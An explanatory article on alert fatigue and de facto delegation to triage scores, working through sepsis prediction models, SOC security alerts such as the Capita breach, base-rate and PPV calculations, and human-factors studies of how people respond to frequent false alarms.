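# Alert fatigue and de facto delegation to triage scores

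## Alerts, scores and what it means for a person to decide

Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts, including valid ones, in people who receive too many alerts or too many unimportant ones. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors and nurses about drug interactions and deteriorating patients, and from security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts watch an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. De facto delegation is a related condition of the whole arrangement rather than of the person receiving the alerts. It occurs when a person is formally responsible for a case but a score, or the default when nobody responds, determines the outcome, regardless of what the case file says.

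An alert, as used here, is a message that software sends to a person because a case meets a rule or its score passes a threshold. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes alerts from bedside monitor alarms because an alarm comes from a device that measures the patient directly, and staff configure and respond to it differently.

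Most alerts depend on a triage score, a number or severity label that determines which cases software shows to a person and in what order. Some scores are simple enough to work out by hand. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for a trial in five hospitals, describes an alert for sepsis, the organ failure that can follow when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. The software gives one point each for systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, 22 or more breaths a minute, and altered consciousness. It sends an alert when the score is two or higher, and this cutoff is called the threshold.

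### A sepsis alert, from record to bedside

The Epic Sepsis Model follows the same design but uses far more data. Epic sells electronic record systems to hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model by August 2025. The model combines 66 features into a score from 0 to 100 for every patient, recalculated every 15 minutes. A higher score means higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses its own threshold.

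Suppose a hospital sets the threshold at 25, and a patient's score rises from 22 to 27 in 15 minutes. An alert appears in the record and prompts the clinician to consider treatment. What happens next depends on local rules. At the children's service in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, which uses fixed criteria instead of Epic's model, the alert goes to the assigned nurse, who informs the physician. The physician reviews the record, marks on a form whether sepsis is ruled out, and orders a standard set of treatments if needed. By contrast, none of the sites in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* required staff to act on a positive screen. At one of them, the alert fired at a score of 10 and a doctor's antibiotic order raised the score, so an alert could appear after the doctor already suspected sepsis.

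Four measures describe how well such a threshold works, and one hospital study supplies an example of each. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston while the Epic model ran silently, its scores hidden from staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them. Taking each patient's highest relevant score and a threshold of 25, they found:

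- Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the software flags, was 62%.
- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, was 87.6%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases, was 14.5%.
- Number needed to evaluate (NNE), the number of alerts that staff must examine to find one real case, was therefore about seven (1 divided by 0.145).

Lowering the alert threshold catches more sepsis but also sends more false alerts. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one hospital to another. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another.

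A clinician overrides the alert by dismissing it or by carrying on without doing what it recommends. The term applies both to a physician who reads the whole record and rules out sepsis and to one who closes the alert without reading it.

### A security alert, from download to data theft

In a SOC, triage means deciding whether an alert is justified or false. Analysts usually do it in a central system that collects logs and alerts from across the network. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. These may not deserve review individually, but on the same machine within a day they may indicate malware and data theft. Software can therefore add up the risk scores of the alerts on each machine and ask a person to review them only when the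 total passes a threshold.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over an attack in March 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives an unusually full record of one alert, with times to the minute.

At 07:52 on 22 March, a Capita employee's device downloaded a malicious file. At 08:00, detection software raised an alert, automatically rated it P2 ("High", the second of four priority levels) and opened a task for an analyst. The alert was in plain English, identified the device and included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. At 12:21, the attacker logged on with an administrator account that gave access to much of the network. At 13:06 the next day, the security software identified QakBot, a program that often precedes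 ransomware, extracting passwords on the first device, but the alert's priority stayed at P2. The security operations centre disconnected the device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, when the attacker already had access elsewhere in the network. The attacker took nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, including the records of some 6.6 million people, and deployed ransomware on the 31st.

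Capita admitted liability but had disputed parts of this account. It said that its software had stopped the suspect process at once, and that the SOC, which could not immediately remove the laptop from the network, had raised a ticket to do so. The ICO answered that Capita had not mentioned the automatic stop in its earlier replies, and that the process had run long enough to bring in the attacker's tools. It also concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have contained the attack. That can't be tested, but the estimate is reasonable because the attacker needed four hours and 21 minutes to reach the administrator account.

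It is less clear whether this was alert fatigue. The SOC is understood to have had one analyst per shift. Capita pointed to an unusual number of alerts that month, but it had responded on time to fewer than 30% of its P2 alerts in every month since November 2022, including months with far fewer alerts. That pattern suggests a shortage of review capacity, the number of alerts a team can examine properly in a given time. An alert can go unread because the analyst has stopped caring about alerts or because no one is free to read it, and the record of unread alerts looks the same in both cases.

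### Pop-ups, worklists and automatic actions

How an alert reaches a person affects how much that person can decide. An interruptive alert, or pop-up, blocks the screen until the user responds. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found this to be the most common form among prediction models in real use. A non-interruptive alert lets the user carry on, like the coloured notice at the side of the anaesthetist's screen in *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*. Hospitals also mix the two. The health system in *Alert to Action* sorts patients into four categories of sepsis risk and shows pop-ups only for the top two.

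A ranked worklist replaces individual alerts with a list of cases in order of score, and staff start at the top. Uetz and colleagues recommend this for SOCs because a fixed threshold usually produces too many alerts or too few, whereas analysts can work down a ranking until their time runs out. The point where they stop is the queue cut-off, and nobody opens the cases below it. Analysts can therefore open one security alert and miss another with equally worrying contents because the second scored slightly lower or arrived on a busier day.

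Software can also act without waiting for a person. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by language-model agents, describes an earlier system called AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones. Suppression is a milder form, in which a rule withholds alerts from people. Hospitals commonly silence alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour period.

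Each of these designs has a default outcome, which is what happens to the case if the reviewer does nothing or clicks past the alert. At Capita, the device stayed connected by default because a person had to isolate it. The default is easy to overlook because it seldom appears on the screen.

### The fixed-score test

One test of whether a person or the score decides a case is whether the outcome would change if the facts in the case file were different but the score stayed the same. If the outcome would not change, even when the new facts call for different handling, this is de facto delegation.

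Two patients both score 30. One has an infected wound and falling blood pressure. The other came back from surgery an hour ago, and the operation explains the fast pulse and raised temperature. A clinician who looks into both may well treat the first and only watch the second, in which case a person has decided. If both receive antibiotics because they scored 30, the score has determined their treatment. If the clinician dismisses both alerts and care continues as planned, their treatment has been settled by default.

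"Outcome" here means what staff or software do with the case, not whether the patient recovers. The changed facts have to be relevant to the patient's care, because a careful doctor will treat two patients alike if they differ only in their room number. The test does not measure effort. A nurse may read every line of a record, but if she has to start the protocol because of the score, her reading changes nothing. One pair of cases does not show much, since any reviewer can agree with a score twice in a row.

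Capita's alert was close to an accidental version of this test. The priority stayed at P2 while the facts grew much worse, with QakBot identified and passwords being extracted, and the outcome didn't change for another 29 hours. Capita told the ICO that staff eventually escalated the alert because of the password theft, but by then the attacker no longer needed the device.

Four routes lead to de facto delegation:

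1. The case is never shown to anyone, because it falls below the threshold or the queue cut-off, or because a rule suppresses it.
2. Staff dismiss every alert, so the default outcome follows whatever the file contains.
3. Staff accept every alert, so the recommendation goes through whatever the file contains.
4. Staff must act on the score, because a protocol or a performance target leaves them no room to do otherwise.

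The definition covers decisions that software effectively makes while the paperwork still lists a human reviewer. It excludes openly automated decisions. An organisation that announces that its software closes low-risk alerts, and takes responsibility for the results, has delegated the decision on purpose.

### Why dismissing alerts can resemble obeying them

A high override rate does not show that people are weighing each case. Nurses at two Duke University hospitals ignored 86% of the alerts from one early-warning score, according to Amusa and colleagues. They were not deferring to the score, but a nurse who dismisses every alert gives the patient's file no more influence over the decision than a nurse who accepts every one. Both responses can also grow from the same pressure. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban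 and colleagues (2026) list both blanket rules that suppress alerts and over-reliance on tools' severity scores among the habits of analysts who face a stream of poor alerts.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether people are using judgement or responding by reflex. The Duke alerts often fired for patients who were stable, so many of the dismissals may have been correct. Amusa and colleagues also describe a sepsis model in San Diego that produced fewer than two alerts per nurse per month. Nurses accepted most of them, possibly because the alerts were good and the nurses had enough time to consider them. There is also disagreement about how to measure alert fatigue itself. The fixed-score test instead checks whether dismissals and acceptances follow the facts.

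Where they do not, the default outcome determines who or what gains the decision.

| Alert | If nobody responds | What settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drug warning that a prescriber can click past | The prescription goes through | The prescriber's original order |
| Sepsis alert with no required action | Care continues as before | The existing care plan |
| Security alert on a device that only an analyst can isolate | The device stays connected | The default, to the attacker's benefit |
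| Antivirus set to block | The software stops the program | The detection rule |
| Low-risk alert that software closes unless an analyst objects | The case closes | The score |

So whether ignoring an alert leaves the decision to a person or to the score depends on a setting that somebody chose earlier. A doctor who ignores a drug warning still makes the decision, but when someone ignores an alert that closes itself, the score determines the outcome.

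On 31 March 2021, antivirus software at Ireland's health service detected two tools on the first infected workstation that ransomware groups often use, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the tools but did not block them. On 14 May, the attackers set off ransomware across the service. In the week before, one hospital and the Department of Health had acted on the alerts they saw and stopped the ransomware from being deployed on their own systems, according to the law firm BLG (2022).

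## Why most alerts about rare events are false

When an event is rare, most alerts about it are false, even if the software is fairly accurate. Cases without the event far outnumber cases with it, so a modest false-positive rate produces more false alerts than true ones. The share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) therefore depends on how common the event is (its prevalence, or base rate) as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

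Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital gives a worked example. Of the encounters that Wong and colleagues analysed there, 4.1% involved sepsis, where an encounter is one emergency visit or hospital stay. With the threshold at 14, sensitivity was 60% and specificity was 83%. In 1,000 such encounters:

- 41 patients have sepsis. The model flags 60% of them, about 25, and misses the other 16.
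- 959 patients do not have sepsis. The model flags 17% of them, about 163.
- Staff receive alerts about 188 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. The PPV is 25 divided by 188, or 13%.

The general formula follows the same steps:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

This formula is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. The numerator is the share of all patients who set off a true alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share who set off a false one.

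If the Michigan model had caught all 41 sepsis cases and still raised 163 false alerts, its PPV would have risen only to 20%. Halving the false alerts while still catching 25 cases would have raised it to 23%. For half of the alerts to be real, specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4% with no loss of sensitivity. Prevalence has just as large an effect. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 28% in a group where one patient in 10 has sepsis, and under 2% where one in 200 does.

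### Version 1 at Michigan

False alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model became a public dispute in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At a threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). So 843 of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

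Many of those 843 true alerts added little. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. If a useful alert is one that pointed to a patient whose treatment was late, one in 38 of all alerts was useful.

The researchers also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Version 1 scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

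Much of that gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way partly predicts what doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis.

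Epic also objected that the study's threshold was low and would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but a higher threshold would have caught fewer than the 33% of cases that the model did catch. The low threshold also doesn't explain the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Later studies broadly agreed with the Michigan figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of version 1, with thresholds of five, six and eight, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

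In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the newer validation of version 2. That is a fair reply, but by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### Version 2 at four health systems

The Michigan example comes from the newer validation, in which Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first tuned version 2 on its own past patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

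| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had a PPV of 7% to 14% on the same encounters at the same 60% sensitivity. But at every site, at least 74% of the patients version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis.

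The table also shows that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients best at MetroHealth, yet its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. However, Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals, in which the model discriminated worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in people who are already very sick.

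Two features of the four-site study may make the model look better than it is in use. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies to the rest, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that were part of the definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years. The study could also make the model look worse than it is, because a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not meet the definition, so some of the "false" alerts may have been correct.

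### Why the burden looks worse per prediction

These PPVs are calculated per patient, and an alert counts as right if sepsis follows at some point in the stay. But each patient receives many scores, with a median of 93 at Michigan. Wong and colleagues therefore also judged every score separately and counted a high score as right only if sepsis began within a fixed period afterward.

The number needed to evaluate (NNE) ranged from 24 at Emory to 69 at Michigan over a four-hour period, from 21 to 35 over 12 hours, and from four to eight over the whole stay. Healthcare Innovation reports a four-hour NNE of 109 for version 1 in the 2021 study. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at their Boston hospitals, where the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% per patient to about 4% per prediction.

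Most of the difference at Michigan comes from the time limit. About one in eight scores above the threshold belonged to a patient who developed sepsis later in the stay, which is close to the result per patient. Only one in 69 came within the four hours before onset. The median true alert came 7.3 hours before onset, so a score that correctly flagged a patient in the morning could count as a false alarm because the sepsis began in the evening. A shorter time limit also makes the event rarer. A patient who develops sepsis on the ninth day of a stay already has hundreds of scores that were not followed by sepsis within four hours.

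The appropriate count depends on what staff do with an alert. The researchers suggest the whole-stay figure for adding a patient to a watchlist. The four-hour figure is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

None of these studies measured how long evaluations take. If each evaluation takes five minutes, staff at Michigan would spend almost six hours on the 69 evaluations needed to find one case within the four-hour period. Staff at Emory would spend two hours per case. Actual times would be shorter, because staff don't repeat the full evaluation when the same patient's score is still high 15 minutes later. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours also reduces the number of alerts, though Wong and colleagues found that PPV stayed low.

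Counting each patient only once gives a more favorable estimate. The Michigan data cover roughly 270 encounters a day, of which the model would flag about 50. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged encounters would take a little over four hours a day and find six or seven patients with sepsis. A hospital with staff available to do this could reasonably decide that it is worthwhile.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

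Security software searches for events that are far rarer than sepsis. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this rarity implies for a small computer network. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. His introductory example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

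For the network, Axelsson assumed a few dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. He supposed that two intrusions occur daily and that each leaves traces in 10 records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million. He then calculated the share of alarms that would be real, which he called the Bayesian detection rate and which is the same thing as PPV:

- If the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real.
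- If it detects 70% of intrusions with the same false alarm rate, 58% are real.
- If it detects every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are real. An event here is a group of 10 records, so two true alarms arrive among about 100 false ones.

Missing nearly a third of the intrusions lowered the share of alarms that were real by eight percentage points, while making false alarms a hundred times more frequent lowered it by 64. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. He also found that several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the one in 100,000 he required, so somewhere between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would be real. A few detectors, mostly ones that looked for the known signatures of particular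 attacks, came close to his standard, but he doubted that results from simulated traffic would hold up on real networks.

Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on them much. Doubling the number of intrusions to four a day would raise the share of true alarms only from 2% to about 4%. His claim that operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false has less support. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships.

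Researchers still use this calculation to judge detectors. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a reported sensitivity of 99% is not enough for operators unless the paper also gives the false alarm rate at the base rate where they will use the detector. Operators who know the PPV must still decide what to do with the alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

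The result of Axelsson's model depends on whether the unit counted is a log record, a group of 10 records or a whole attack, just as the results of the sepsis studies depend on whether it is a score or a patient. He called this the unit of analysis problem and did not resolve it.

### What moving the threshold gains and loses

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how many more cases a lower threshold catches and how many more false alerts it produces. The researchers ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US. The table converts their percentages into patients per 1,000 encounters. About 29 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis.

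| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 24 | 18 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 5 | 12 |
| False alerts | 187 | about 70 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 20% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one finds between six and seven more patients with sepsis and adds about 117 false alerts, or roughly 18 for each extra patient. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about an hour and a half on false alerts for each additional case. The average at the lower threshold is about nine evaluations, or 45 minutes, per case. This average understates the time needed to find the additional cases, which is what matters when choosing between the two thresholds.

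The balance also changes with the group of patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, about 10% had sepsis, and the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against specificity was 18 instead of nine. PPV at that threshold was 19.5%, but 36% of these patients reached it. A hospital that uses the same threshold for everyone therefore makes different trade-offs on different wards, even if no one intended it. Likewise, Epic's recommended starting point of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

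A low false alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a high threshold can reduce false alarms while also causing the detector to miss attacks. For this reason, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) says that both rates must come from the same detector at the same setting, and it does not name a false alarm rate that would be acceptable everywhere. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many alerts the staff can examine. Both vary by hospital or company and can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

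### What a better model changes

A better model can catch more cases for the same number of false alerts, or raise fewer false alerts for the same number of cases, but a hospital's PPV may barely rise if the condition also becomes less common. At Michigan, version 1 in 2021 and version 2 in the later study both wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. Sensitivity nearly doubled, from 33% to 60%, but PPV rose only from 12% to 13% because the share of encounters involving sepsis fell from 7% to 4.1%. At the earlier prevalence, version 2 would have reached a PPV of about 20%. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

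Dutta and colleagues found the same effect within a single set of patients by changing only the definition of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for federal quality reporting and 0.89 under the one on which Epic had trained it. But PPV was lower under the federal definition, at 6.8% compared with 11.4% for Epic's, because fewer than half as many patients met the federal one. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't reliably indicate how many alerts will be false. PPV in that study never passed 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

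Security detectors that use large language models have the same problem. *HIDBench* (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on logs from computers under simulated attack. On one set of machines, average PPV fell from 84% in an older dataset to 24% in a newer, harder one. On another set, it fell from 78% to 7%. Newer models may well do better, but the drop shows that a detector's results can differ greatly between networks, and the low base rate magnifies the effect of any increase in false alarms.

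More evidence about each case can help where a better score does not. Of the 188 patients flagged in the Michigan example, 13% have sepsis, so a second check starts from a much higher base rate than the first. If that check were exactly as accurate as the model and used independent information, the PPV among patients flagged by both would be about 35%, but the check would wrongly clear 10 of the 25 real cases. Another score from the same model 15 minutes later is not an independent check, because it uses mostly the same data. A nurse who examines the patient can notice things that are missing from the record, and Wong and colleagues recommend bedside screening by nurses as a second check.

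Whether a PPV of 13% is tolerable depends on what follows the alert. If it is a five-minute look, eight looks to find one patient with a life-threatening condition may be worthwhile. If it is a course of antibiotics, about seven in every eight patients treated do not have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues formalized this comparison with decision curve analysis, which weighs cases caught against false alerts according to how sure a clinician wants to be before acting. Someone willing to act on a 10% chance of sepsis, for instance, accepts nine false alerts for each real one. The model gave a net benefit only when the required certainty was low, as it is when a false alert does little harm.

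Because most of these alerts are false, dismissing one is usually correct. A nurse at Michigan who dismissed every alert without opening a record would be right about 87% of the time, but would miss every case of sepsis the model had found.

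## Why people stop weighing each alert

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how people slide from reading each alert to clearing it unread. They overlap, but each predicts something different:

- Overload: attention is limited, so people with more work, more complicated cases or more alerts per case will accept a smaller share of their alerts.
- Desensitisation: people get used to a signal, so the response to a new alert will start high and fall with exposure, even if the alert is as accurate as ever.
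- The "cry wolf" effect, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984: false alarms destroy trust, so people respond late or not at all to a source that is often wrong.
- Probability matching: people respond to about the same share of alarms as have turned out to be true.
- Missing rare targets: people who do look will overlook more real cases as those cases become scarcer.

The right fix depends on the cause. If desensitisation is the cause, a hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look. If overload is the cause, changing how alerts look will achieve little, and the hospital should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the workload.

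### Overload against desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested these two explanations on the same records. They followed 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians saw 99,649 patients and received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders were for recommended care, such as vaccines, cancer screening or blood tests for people with diabetes, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested.

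To study overload, the researchers measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and its complexity by alerts per visit and by how many illnesses the patients had. They also wanted to count uninformative alerts, but they couldn't judge more than a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats instead. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. The table compares reminder acceptance among clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

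| Measure | Median | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 790 | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Illness score of patients | 0.3 | 18.9% | 23.5% |

The number of reminders per visit made a large difference to acceptance, while the amount of work made almost none. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so if one clinician accepts 20% of her reminders, an otherwise similar colleague who gets one more per visit would accept about 14%. Each five-point increase in the percentage of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The effect of patients' illnesses narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment.

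Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate little room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of them and physicians 0.2%. Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures).

To test whether clinicians became desensitised to reminders, Ancker and colleagues plotted 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance of six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study and kept for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

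The study supported the part of the overload hypothesis about alerts per visit and repeats, but not the part about total workload, and it found no support for desensitisation. Each of these results needs some caution. The study compared clinicians with one another, and a reminder that a clinician ignores can return at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who ignore more reminders may therefore receive more of them, and more repeats, which would produce the same results even if volume had no effect on attention. Visits per year are also a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is, since a part-time doctor can be as rushed as a full-time one. Contrary to the overload hypothesis, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspected that something about patients on many drugs explained this.

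The test of desensitisation was small, and clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the six new ones arrived. But in an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) still defines alert fatigue as clinicians' "progressive desensitisation" to alerts.

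Other evidence on volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. They also cite a study in which expert reviewers identified drug-interaction alerts that staff had wrongly overridden. The only factor linked to those mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than a high override rate, which also counts correct overrides.

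### Learning how often the alarm is right

Repeats could lower acceptance because a clinician who has seen the same reminder four times for the same patient has learned that it seldom brings anything new. This explanation has little to do with overload. The cry wolf effect and probability matching both predict such a drop in acceptance, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that probability matching may play a role.

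Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the classic experiment on matching in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms from civilian cockpits. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the chance that an alarm was true. The other 10% or so either answered every alarm or ignored them all.

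Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who knows nothing else about each alarm, though it feels reasonable. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. A student who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). At 25% reliability, ignoring every alarm beats matching by the same margin.

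The calculation changes when a missed case is worse than a wasted check, but matching is still not the best strategy. If missing sepsis is ten times as bad as checking a healthy patient, a nurse should check every alert as long as more than one in 11 is real, and at Michigan about one in eight was. A nurse who matched instead would follow up about 25 of the 188 alerts in every 1,000 encounters. If she picked them without using the patients' records, she would reach about three of the 25 patients with sepsis.

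*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments in which people kept matching even though real money was at stake and the outcomes contained no pattern to find. Many of the matchers rated always choosing the likelier option as the better strategy once someone described it to them. Matchers also scored lower than those who always chose the likelier option on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. The paper concludes that matching is an intuitive response that deliberation can correct but often doesn't.

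People who match respond to the source of the alerts rather than to the individual case. A nurse who follows up a random 13% of her sepsis alerts has the same override rate as one who reads the records and chooses the right 13%.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

People can depend on an alarm through compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing and turning to other work when it is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction, argued that false alarms should weaken compliance and missed events should weaken reliance.

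Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and a fault occurred in half of the 80 test trials. Some students had no help, and for others a synthetic voice announced faults with varying reliability. Accuracy in the table is d′, a measure of how well people distinguish faults from normal readings (higher is better).

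| Warning system | Faults announced | False alarms | Average response time | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose system gave many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no warning system. When an alarm was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect system. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones, so their answers still followed the gauge. At a positive predictive value of 56% (40 true alarms out of 72), the cry wolf effect appeared as delay and extra checking rather than indifference to the alarms.

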